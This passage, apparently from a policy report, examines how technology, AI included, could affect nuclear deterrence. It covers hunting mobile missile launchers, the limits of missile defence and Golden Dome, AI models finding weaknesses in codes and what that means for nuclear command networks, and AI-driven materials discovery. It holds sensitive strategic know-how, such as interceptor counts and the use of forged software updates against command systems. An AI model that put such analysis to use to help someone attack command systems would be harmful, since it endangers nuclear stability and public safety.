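But the satellite also needs a clear line of sight. Li estimated that three-storey buildings or steep hills beside a road would give a radar satellite roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing a launcher, and that trees on both sides would give it almost no chance. A launcher's crew can predict when satellites will pass and choose which side of a building to hide behind.

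Automated analysis helps to search the large volume of images. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can study, and that military parades supply pictures for training software to recognise launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads among a million lorries. Software that recognised 99 per cent of the launchers but mistook one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher would produce 99 correct detections and 1,000 false ones. If it mistook only one in 100,000, it would produce ten false detections, few enough to check or even attack. The defender could undo much of this gain with 200 convincing decoys.

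Mobile launchers are also easier to find because they need escorts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a mobile missile needs guards in their own vehicles and usually a separate crew for the warhead. These groups have to communicate, and an opponent can monitor their messages and track their vehicles with drones, satellites or hacked security cameras. Software that combined this evidence could find a launcher that no single sensor had recognised, and a decoy would need a convincing escort to fool it.

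### How exposed are mobile forces?

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that finding mobile missiles has since become easier because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors can watch continuously and transmit their data immediately. They recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

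Li's older study supports part of their case. He assumed that China had 20 mobile DF-31 missiles and no effective warning system, and that the United States knew each launcher's location when it fired its own missiles. Destroying a launcher moving at 40 km/h would then take 8 to 16 warheads. Even at 90 km/h, which would be technically difficult, it would take at most 80 warheads per launcher, or 1,600 for the whole force, and the United States had 1,632 suitable warheads on its submarines. Movement alone would therefore not save the launchers, and Li advised China to move them occasionally during bad weather in peacetime, then hide them again.

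If destroying each launcher takes 8 to 16 warheads, an attacker would need 800 to 1,600 to destroy 100 launchers. The United States now deploys about 1,770 warheads for all purposes. Adding launchers helps even against an opponent that can find them all, because each one uses up some of the attacker's warheads. Extra submarines give much less protection against an opponent that can locate them precisely.

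Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. This is consistent with Lieber and Press's view of vulnerability but suggests a different conclusion about deterrence, since China appears to have thought a modest chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. Wu's latest case, 2010, predates most of China's recent nuclear expansion.

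MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, challenges Lieber and Press most directly. He simulated constellations of radar satellites and the attacks they would support on two opponents, one as strong as the attacker and one weaker. Tracking mobile missile launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. He concluded that such satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles.

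MacDonald's cost estimate is likely to go out of date sooner than the rest of his argument, because satellites are becoming cheaper and AI may speed this up. His point about countermeasures matters more, because netting over a road blocks the satellites' view no matter how many there are. But he studied only radar satellites. Lieber and Press rely on many kinds of sensor working together, and some of these can detect things that netting doesn't hide, such as radio calls.

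*Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) found that forces in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo wars had hidden successfully by moving among civilian traffic, buildings and woods, and that this worked particularly well for long-range mobile missiles. Those wars came before modern image recognition, which could make hiding harder now. But the attackers largely controlled the air, whereas an attacker might not control it over Russia or China.

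### Three chances to intercept

A missile that survives on the ground passes through three phases of flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined whether the United States could, within the next 15 years, stop one North Korean intercontinental missile or ten launched together. It excluded multiple and manoeuvring warheads and the larger, more advanced Russian and Chinese forces. It concluded that American defences were weak even against this limited threat and would probably remain so.

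The boost phase is the three to five minutes when a missile's engines are burning. The exhaust is easy to see and the warhead is still attached, so one hit stops everything the missile carries. But the interceptor has to start close by. The study found no place on land or at sea from which even a very fast interceptor could protect Boston against a solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 launched from north-western North Korea.

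During the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender time for more than one attempt to intercept it, but there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release many balloons that look like warheads, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the others. A nuclear explosion in space would also interfere with radar. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across, making it hard for radars to track anything behind it.

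The main American defence against intercontinental missiles works in this phase. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, and pimpale puts the success rate of each at 55 per cent. If failures were independent, four interceptors would have a 96 per cent chance of destroying one warhead. But if the missile also released ten convincing decoys, firing four interceptors at each of the 11 objects would use all 44. Failures may also not be independent, and the American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors don't help if they share a design flaw or all aim at decoys.

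The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance slows light decoys more than warheads, so the two are easier to tell apart, but interceptors must be very near whatever they protect. The United States would need interceptors around every city and base an opponent might target.

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the first version of the study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Supporters of missile defence also point to Israel's Iron Dome, which reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* says those are simple short-range rockets, so stopping them is little evidence that a system could stop intercontinental missiles.

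### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of place

Interceptors in orbit could pass over a launch site that ships and aircraft cannot safely approach, but each would be over any given country for only a small part of the time. In the American Physical Society's calculation for a liquid-fuelled missile, an interceptor could reach about 1,000 kilometres, so it could cover a circle of about 3 million square kilometres at any moment. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 360 million square kilometres that the orbits pass over. Covering the whole area would take about 115 interceptors even if the circles fitted together perfectly. Because the circles overlap and leave gaps, the study's figure is 400 interceptors for one missile.

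The number also rises with the size of the salvo and with any time allowed to decide whether to fire. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, while the Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170.

| Missiles launched together | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
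| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume perfectly reliable interceptors and leave Alaska and the northern cities of the other states undefended. Allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire requires another 20,000 interceptors against ten solid-fuelled missiles. A government could avoid buying them by letting software make the decision, but it would then have to trust the software not to mistake a satellite launch for an attack. The attacker also benefits from launching all its missiles at once, because new interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into position to replace those already used.

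### Which limits could a discovery ease?

Some of these limits depend on technology that could improve. Others follow from geometry or from choices that the attacker controls.

| Limit | What research could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Telling warheads from decoys | Better sensors, and software that combines their data | The attacker designs the decoys and can disguise the warhead |
| Interceptor mass | Lighter electronics and structures | Each interceptor needs fuel to chase an accelerating missile |
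| Launch cost | Cheaper reusable rockets | The defence still needs thousands of interceptors and regular replacements |
| Time to fire | Faster recognition of a launch | The missile's engines may burn out before an interceptor arrives |
| Laser power | Stronger beams, given better power supplies and heat-resistant materials | The laser needs a clear line of sight and several seconds on the target |
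| Position in orbit | Faster interceptors, which reach further | Most would still be over the wrong part of the Earth |

Software that distinguishes decoys from warheads needs examples to learn from, and the attacker controls most of them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state could deliberately mislead others in missile tests it expected them to watch. Even an excellent algorithm can use only the differences between decoys and warheads that its sensors can detect.

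A laser beam arrives almost instantly, so a laser weapon would have much less trouble reaching a missile in time. According to the American Physical Society, a 3-megawatt laser held on a missile for 5 to 20 seconds could disable a liquid-fuelled one about 600 kilometres away, or a solid-fuelled one about 300 kilometres away. The US Navy's 60-kilowatt HELIOS laser has one-fiftieth of that power, and the society does not expect a 3-megawatt laser weapon within 15 years. The X-ray laser of the 1980s was meant to avoid having to hold a beam on the target, but it never worked.

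Cost has changed the most so far. The study assumed that each interceptor and its orbiting housing would together weigh about 600 kilograms and cost $32 million to $54 million a tonne to build and launch. On those figures, the 5,500 interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-15s would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. The study estimates that Starlink communications satellites cost about $3 million a tonne. At that price, the interceptors would cost about $10 billion, but they may never become that cheap because they would have to be much more reliable than communications satellites.

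Adding missiles would still be cheaper than adding interceptors. At Starlink's price, the defence would spend about $1 billion to counter each extra Hwasong-15 and $6.5 billion to counter each extra Hwasong-18, while the study prices an extra missile at about $20 million. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. Even if the defence's costs fell that far and the attacker's did not, the defence would spend 5 to 32 times as much as the attacker on each extra missile.

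A much richer state might accept that ratio if it had to stop only a few missiles. pimpale imagines about 100,000 orbiting interceptors that would stop the missiles that survived a first strike. By the American Physical Society's figures, these could counter about 62 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together from one region, or 28 if someone took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. They could not stop a full Russian attack, but they might stop what was left of a smaller arsenal.

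### Decoys, salvos and other routes

A defender would need years to build such a system, and opponents could watch the work and respond for much less money. Decoy balloons are cheap, but they help an attacker only after its missiles' engines stop. An attacker could counter orbiting interceptors by launching decoy rockets, making its missiles burn faster or firing them all from one area. It could also attack the interceptors with anti-satellite weapons, perhaps while the defender was still putting them into orbit.

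Nuclear weapons can also avoid missile defences. The American Physical Society lists short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast, low-flying cruise missiles and weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles underwater. An attacker could also smuggle a bomb into the country in advance. These routes are slower or riskier than an intercontinental missile, but retaliation doesn't have to be fast to deter.

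### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, now called Golden Dome. In September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, gave priority to the narrower goal of stopping an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing defences. The second, due in 2035, depends on technologies the Pentagon has yet to develop, such as lasers and quantum devices.

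The orbiting interceptors are not yet a working system. By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed ground tests of components. The tests included sending data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft engines. Flight tests are to begin in 2027, and each team that passes will receive $126 million. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) considers the design more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for orbiting interceptors from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

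Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fulfil all of Trump's order. The two figures probably describe different systems, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the office on its design. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme had committed all its available funding by November and still expected a first working capability by summer 2028. Senators have asked for an independent cost estimate. A former defence official quoted in Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026) doubts that the programme will survive a change of president.

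A defence designed to stop North Korean missiles could worry larger powers. China might have only ten or twenty missiles left after an American first strike, about as many as North Korea might launch. The American Physical Society warns that orbiting interceptors meant for North Korean missiles would also threaten China's. Interceptors in the orbits it studied could not reach missiles fired from Russia's present launch sites, but the United States could readily add others that could.

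## Could AI-driven cryptanalysis disrupt the control of nuclear forces?

A new way to break a code might need only computers that a state already owns, unlike a new way to find submarines or stop missiles. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in several codes, including some that protect the internet today. Launch orders appear to depend on a stronger kind of code, with keys that people carry by hand, so an opponent would find the orders very hard to forge. The networks that carry plans, supply records and software updates are more exposed.

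### Secret keys, public keys and signatures

A secret-key code uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message, so both ends need a copy. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001. Its keys are 128, 192 or 256 binary digits (bits) long. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. The harder problem is getting the key to both ends secretly.

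Public-key codes solve that problem with a pair of keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can unscramble it. The code is safe as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. RSA, an older public-key code, relies on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve codes rely on a different mathematical problem and use shorter keys. Because public-key codes are slow, two computers normally use one only to agree on a secret key, then switch to a code such as AES. An eavesdropper who breaks the first step gets the secret key and can read everything that follows, however strong AES is.

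A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. The sender creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check who sent the message and that nobody has altered it. Two people who share a secret key can get similar assurance from a short authentication code that only someone with the key could produce.

An opponent that breaks encryption can read messages, perhaps for years without anyone noticing. One that breaks digital signatures can forge messages, but a forgery is useful only if someone acts on it, and the recipient may become suspicious. Elliptic curves, unlike some codes, are used for both encryption and signatures, so a weakness in them could allow both reading and forging.

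According to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), secret-key codes should resist AI better than public-key codes because their designers can make them as messy as they like. A public-key code needs a mathematical structure tidy enough to give the key's owner a shortcut, and people have found only a handful of these. Too few researchers have studied even RSA to rule out a better attack. A large quantum computer would widen the difference by breaking RSA and elliptic curves, while the best known quantum attack on AES only halves the key's effective length, leaving a 256-bit key as strong as a 128-bit key is now.

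### What codes do in nuclear command and control

Governments publish little about the codes that control nuclear weapons, so most public knowledge of the American system comes from former officers and officials. By their accounts, the president identifies himself to the military with codes printed on a card. A command centre then broadcasts an order about as long as a text message. Officers in a launch centre or on a submarine take a sealed code from a safe, compare it with the one in the order, and act only if the two match.

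Couriers deliver the sealed codes in advance. If the codes are random, no mathematical discovery will help an opponent predict the next one. The real format is secret, but a forger who had to guess eight random letters would have one chance in 209 billion. Couriers also carry keys for much of the military's radio equipment, and the weakness there is the people who handle them. The naval spy John Walker sold lists of keys to Moscow, so the Soviet Union could read American messages without breaking any cipher.

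The slow radio links to submarines are another reason to use secret keys. Very-low-frequency radio, which reaches a few metres below the surface, may carry only 50 bits a second. At that rate, a 16-byte authentication code takes less than three seconds to send. A signature in the strongest version of ML-DSA, a new American standard, is 4,627 bytes long and would take more than 12 minutes. Launch orders to submarines are therefore unlikely to depend on such signatures.

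The table gives the likely uses of each kind of code. Which systems use which is mostly secret.

| Kind of code | Likely use in nuclear command and control | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-key encryption | Radio and satellite links for orders, warnings and reports | Reading messages |
| Secret authentication codes | Showing that a launch order is genuine | Forging an order |
| Public-key encryption | Agreeing on keys for computer networks, such as those for planning and supply | Reading messages, including recorded ones |
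| Digital signatures | Checking software updates and users' identities | Installing false software or posing as a user |

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, publishes a list of approved codes for commercial equipment in national security systems. It also designs classified ciphers that are not on the list. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) warns that quantum computing threatens cryptography that already protects "critical mission functions", but its foreword names no nuclear system. Even less is public about other countries. China and Russia both have national signature standards based on elliptic curves, and it is unknown whether their nuclear forces use them.

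### Two attacks in July

AI companies announced four sets of findings in 2026, and rumours often confused them.

| Announced | What AI models found | Is the target in use? | Could anyone carry out the attack now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | A faster attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | No | Only on HAWK-256, a small test version |
| 28 July | A faster attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 | Only the full ten-round cipher | No |
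| 30 November | A quantum attack on mathematics related to two post-quantum standards | Yes | No |
| 2 and 5 December | Undisclosed weaknesses in present cryptography | Yes | Not public |

HAWK was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

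For HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. It recovered a key in three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The versions meant for real use were still impractical to break. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports a reduction from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512. At a billion billion operations a second, that would still take about ten million years. Doubling HAWK's key size would have restored its strength but removed its main attraction, efficiency. HAWK left the competition the next day, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

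The second July result concerned AES-128, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to judge how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the full cipher is unaffected. Even the seven-round attack requires the attacker to first get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

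Mythos produced the AES result in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right. The HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the program and see whether it recovered a key. A state looking for usable attacks would mostly want ones like the HAWK attack, which AI can easily test.

Mythos did better against less famous ciphers. It found an attack that breaks 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack was impractical. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny. That could include militaries' secret ciphers, which few outsiders have tested, though an opponent would have to learn a cipher's design before using AI to study it.

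The models also had clear limits in July. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of tests that Anthropic developed with academics, included a recent human attack on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, and varied how much data the models had. Some models succeeded with moderate amounts of data, but only by an elementary method, and none matched the human result with the least data. However, *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) relays the finding that models found a design flaw in one scheme and an error in the security proof of another, both apparently unknown before.

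### The lattice papers

NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which they use for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography written by an internal version of Claude, with proofs checked in Lean. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack for a quantum computer and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

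The attack matters because of how the number of operations it needs grows with the size of the code. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack on a code of size *n* takes 2^(0.3*n*) operations and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At a size of 1,024, the old attack takes about 2³⁰⁷ operations and the new one 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new one offers no advantage. At a size of 8,192, the old attack takes about 2²⁴⁵⁸ and the new one 2²¹⁹⁷, so the new one is faster. Making the code bigger therefore adds less protection than its designers expected, although the code is no weaker at its present size.

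An outside panel of cryptographers reached a similar verdict on the real attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the computation it requires "galactic", a term for methods that outperform others only on problems too large to matter. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the lowest security levels of the standards; the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code. But the panel expects researchers to improve the quantum attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards.

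### A significant threat, but not an immediate and widespread one

On 2 December, two US government statements described a different set of discoveries. NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting codes in use, which together with quantum computing presented "a significant threat". In a joint statement, NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the codes in use.

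The two statements are compatible. The first warned the owners of sensitive systems, some of which must stay secure for decades, about dangers that included future quantum computers. The second denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a threat to a few valuable targets now, or to many targets later. An attack that cost millions of dollars per key would pose little threat to the public, but a government might well spend that much to break a key used by a rival's nuclear forces.

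Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies' researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the codes or publish their methods. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid.

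Later reports point to elliptic curves. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 7 December that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography and that exploiting it would not require a quantum computer. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target might be 256-bit curves. It also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Schneier noted, however, that cryptographers call a code broken if any attack beats its intended strength. P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ operations to defeat, so an attack that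 took 2¹¹⁰ would count as a break even though it would be impractical.

If these reports are right, American nuclear systems may have avoided the worst effects. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to find and remove several codes, none of which were approved for national security systems. The NSA's older list for those systems requires 384-bit elliptic curves. However, the instruction to look for unapproved codes suggests that the agency expects some operators to find them. It is also unknown whether the attack could extend to larger curves.

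Nobody outside government can say whether an intelligence agency had already found these weaknesses. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and the NSA and its foreign counterparts have employed mathematicians to look for such weaknesses for decades. An agency that found them would have a strong reason to keep the discovery secret.

### Exposed locations and plans

An opponent that could read a navy's messages might learn where to look for its submarines. On the earlier figures, searching 10 million square kilometres in one day would take 6,240 attack submarines or 1,560 aircraft. If a decrypted order narrowed the area to 200,000 square kilometres, the search would take one-fiftieth as many, or about 125 submarines or 31 aircraft. That reduction is larger than any plausible improvement in sonar would bring, and it would require no new sensor.

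Obtaining such an order would be difficult. A missile submarine on patrol listens for messages and rarely transmits, so an adversary can intercept little from it. The navy can hand the captain written orders before departure and limit how many people know the patrol area. If it sends changes by radio using secret-key encryption and hand-carried keys, a break in elliptic-curve cryptography would not expose those changes.

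Less sensitive messages would be easier to decrypt and could still help an adversary follow submarines. Supply requests, crew travel plans and dockyard schedules may pass over ordinary networks that use public-key encryption, and together they could reveal when a submarine will leave port. This would be most useful against the British and French fleets, the two most exposed to pursuit from port, though both navies could create false signs of departure.

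Mobile launchers have to communicate with their escorts and commanders more often, but information about their position goes out of date quickly. Codebreaking would therefore threaten launchers much more if the opponent could read messages within minutes and direct satellites to the right roads. Information about war plans stays useful for longer. A state that knew which signs its rival would treat as preparations for an attack could try to avoid showing them.

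### Forged and doubted orders

Nuclear commanders want their weapons always to work when the proper authority orders it and never to work otherwise. A forged order would threaten the second aim. The forger would need the right sealed code, the right message format and access to a channel that the crew was monitoring. Many American weapons also have locks that prevent arming without a further code, and no one person can launch. British submarines reportedly have no such locks and depend more on the crew following procedure. As far as the public knows, none of these barriers relies on RSA or elliptic curves, so a breakthrough against public-key cryptography would do little to defeat them.

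An opponent could more easily make commanders doubt genuine messages than forge a launch order. With forged credentials, it might put false reports into the networks that officers use to follow a crisis, and officers who found one might distrust the rest. A public announcement that a cryptographic system had failed could create some of the same doubt before anyone exploited the failure. A crew could still check a launch order against its sealed code, but the officials advising the president would have no such simple test for every intelligence report and video call.

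Governments send nuclear orders by several routes, including satellites, aircraft and land-based radio. If each of five links had a 20 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing all five would be about 0.03 per cent. But if all five checked messages with the same code, and an opponent had a 1 per cent chance of defeating it, a complete failure would be about thirty times as likely to come from the broken code as from five separate faults. This is a common-cause failure, the same kind of risk that submarines of a single class face, and adding links would reduce it only if they used different codes.

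Signed software is probably the most dangerous target. Many devices install an update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature, so anyone who could forge the signature could get those devices to accept malicious software. That software could not supply a sealed launch code, but it might disable radios or the computers that control launches on a chosen day. An opponent trying to block retaliation would find that more useful than a forged order.

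Even so, the attacker would have to deliver the update. Much nuclear equipment has no connection to outside networks, and technicians install its software by hand under supervision. The attacker would need to corrupt updates for several kinds of equipment before they reached the technicians, without any test revealing the changes. Some old equipment is less vulnerable because it has little software to replace, while newer equipment is easier to maintain but gives an attacker more ways in.

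### Traffic stored for later

States record encrypted messages they cannot yet read, hoping to decrypt them later. The NSA calls this "harvest now, decrypt later", and its officials say adversaries are already doing it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested a simple test of the danger. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the number until someone can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some messages will be readable while they still need to be secret.

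For nuclear forces, *x*, the time a secret must stay secret, varies widely. A submarine's position matters for about a day, and a launch code matters only until it expires. Patrol habits and communication procedures may stay the same for years. Information about a submarine's noise or a warhead's design could remain valuable for fifty years. If a navy takes four years to replace its encryption, breaking the old encryption at any time in the next 54 years would expose some messages about its submarines' noise while they still mattered.

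Old technical reports, once decrypted, could also help an opponent train its sonar software, because their noise measurements would supply some of the labelled examples that navies keep secret. The full recordings may be too large for a navy to send over a network often, but summaries would also help.

A message encrypted with AES-256, a secret-key cipher, and a hand-delivered key should stay secret even if every present public-key code fails. But if two computers used a public-key code to agree on the key, an eavesdropper who recorded that exchange and the message could eventually read both. Replacing the code protects only later messages. A country can change patrol habits and procedures that an opponent may have learned from earlier ones, but it cannot easily change the sound of a submarine.

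Digital signatures carry a different risk. Forging one on an old message usually achieves nothing, but a device that still trusts the old signature scheme will accept a forged signature on a new message. In October, NSA (2026) named this danger "trust now, exploit later".

### Replacing the codes

The United States had planned to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2035, and in 2026 it brought several deadlines forward. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs the change in civilian agencies. It does not apply to national security systems, which include the most sensitive military networks and have their own rules.

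| Date | Requirement | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New commercial equipment must support quantum-resistant codes | National security systems |
| First half of 2027 | Own systems moved to post-quantum cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own choice |
| 2030 | Old equipment that cannot support the new codes goes out of use | National security systems |
| 31 December 2030 | New methods for agreeing on keys | Federal agencies' most important systems |
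| 31 December 2031 | New digital signatures | Federal agencies' most important systems |

The last two dates come from a presidential order of June 2026 (Ars Technica, *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, 2026). Sources disagree on the deadline for the remaining federal systems. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish, while Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says that the order moved the final deadline to 2030. The dates may change again, because the day after the NSA's warning, NIST (2026) promised a faster timetable for retiring the old codes.

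Some existing equipment cannot be updated to use new codes, whatever the deadline. Many devices contain a root of trust, a small piece of hardware with a built-in key that checks the device's software each time it starts. The manufacturer may have permanently fixed the cryptographic code for this check in the chip. The NSA says such parts "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", so the owner has to replace the hardware. For systems that cannot yet change, the agency suggests larger versions of established codes, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. That would help against a weakness confined to small elliptic curves but not against a large quantum computer.

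Nuclear forces probably have more of this equipment than most users because their weapons stay in service for so long. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, for example, began two years before the NSA released its list of quantum-resistant codes. A navy can replace a submarine's radios and computers during a refit, but it refits only a few boats at a time. Parts inside missiles and satellites are harder to reach, and most satellites cannot be refitted.

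Soghoian warns that rushing to upgrade encryption could take important systems down. For nuclear forces, a faulty update could cut the link between a government and its submarines, just as an attack could. Commanders can limit this risk by upgrading one link at a time, though that prolongs their dependence on the old encryption.

The new codes ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on related lattice problems, so one discovery might defeat both, and the November papers made that somewhat easier to imagine. According to Stern (2026), the NSA's list has two non-lattice schemes for signing software, but ML-KEM is its only public-key method for agreeing on keys. CIRG recommends combining codes with different mathematical foundations, so that an opponent would have to break all of them, and building equipment whose codes the owner can replace quickly.

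AI can also strengthen codes if defenders use it first. Cryptography Engineering describes this as the best possible time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is already choosing new codes and can discard the weak ones. The attack on HAWK, for example, came before anyone depended on the scheme. This does not help chips already sealed inside missiles. The companies that found the December weaknesses also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research.

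## What could new materials and better batteries change?

A new material takes years to be used in a weapon, because someone has to make it in quantity, check that it lasts and build something out of it. Researchers have used AI to propose hundreds of thousands of new compounds since 2023, but laboratories have made few of them. Better batteries are closer to use, though they would help slow drones that need to stay at sea much more than fast ones chasing a submarine.

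### From prediction to powder

A search for new materials usually starts by checking whether candidate compounds are stable. A compound is stable if no mixture of other substances containing the same atoms in the same proportions has lower energy. Otherwise, it can in principle break down into that mixture. Calculating these energies from quantum physics is slow, so researchers train neural networks on earlier results, use them to screen millions of candidates quickly, and run the full calculation only on the most promising. Other networks predict properties such as hardness or conductivity, and generative models propose crystals that should have a requested property.

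A laboratory then has to make the compound, often by mixing and heating powders, check with X-rays that the right crystal has formed, and measure its properties. In some laboratories, software uses each result to choose the next experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) describes one such system, CAMEO, which linked an AI planner to a powerful X-ray source and found a new material for computer memory.

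The best-known search for new materials is GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It examined about 2.2 million crystal structures and labelled some 380,000 as stable. Generous and colleagues equate those 380,000 with 160 years of earlier work. The 2026 review gives a figure of 800 years, apparently because it counts all 2.2 million structures.

### What became of the 380,000

The label "stable" depends on an approximate calculation. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, compared GNoME's labels with a second method's results for 139,541 materials. About 13 per cent of the materials labelled stable were not stable by the second method. The share was 4 per cent for one group of metallic compounds and 31 per cent for a group of oxides containing metals such as iron, nickel and copper. Many battery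 cathodes and the best-known high-temperature superconductors are also oxides of such metals, so the label may be least reliable for the materials where a discovery would matter most. Neither method is known to be right in any given case, and GNoME's creators chose which materials to recalculate, so these percentages may not apply to the rest.

Critics have also questioned whether the compounds are new in any useful sense. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri argued in 2024 that many were trivial variants of known materials or implausible mixtures of many elements. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested part of this criticism against 167,500 entries in a database of known crystals. They grouped the crystals by structure and checked how many of 5,000 published GNoME proposals fell into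 groups that existed by 2010. About 36 per cent did, compared with 61 per cent of the crystals that experimenters reported after that year.

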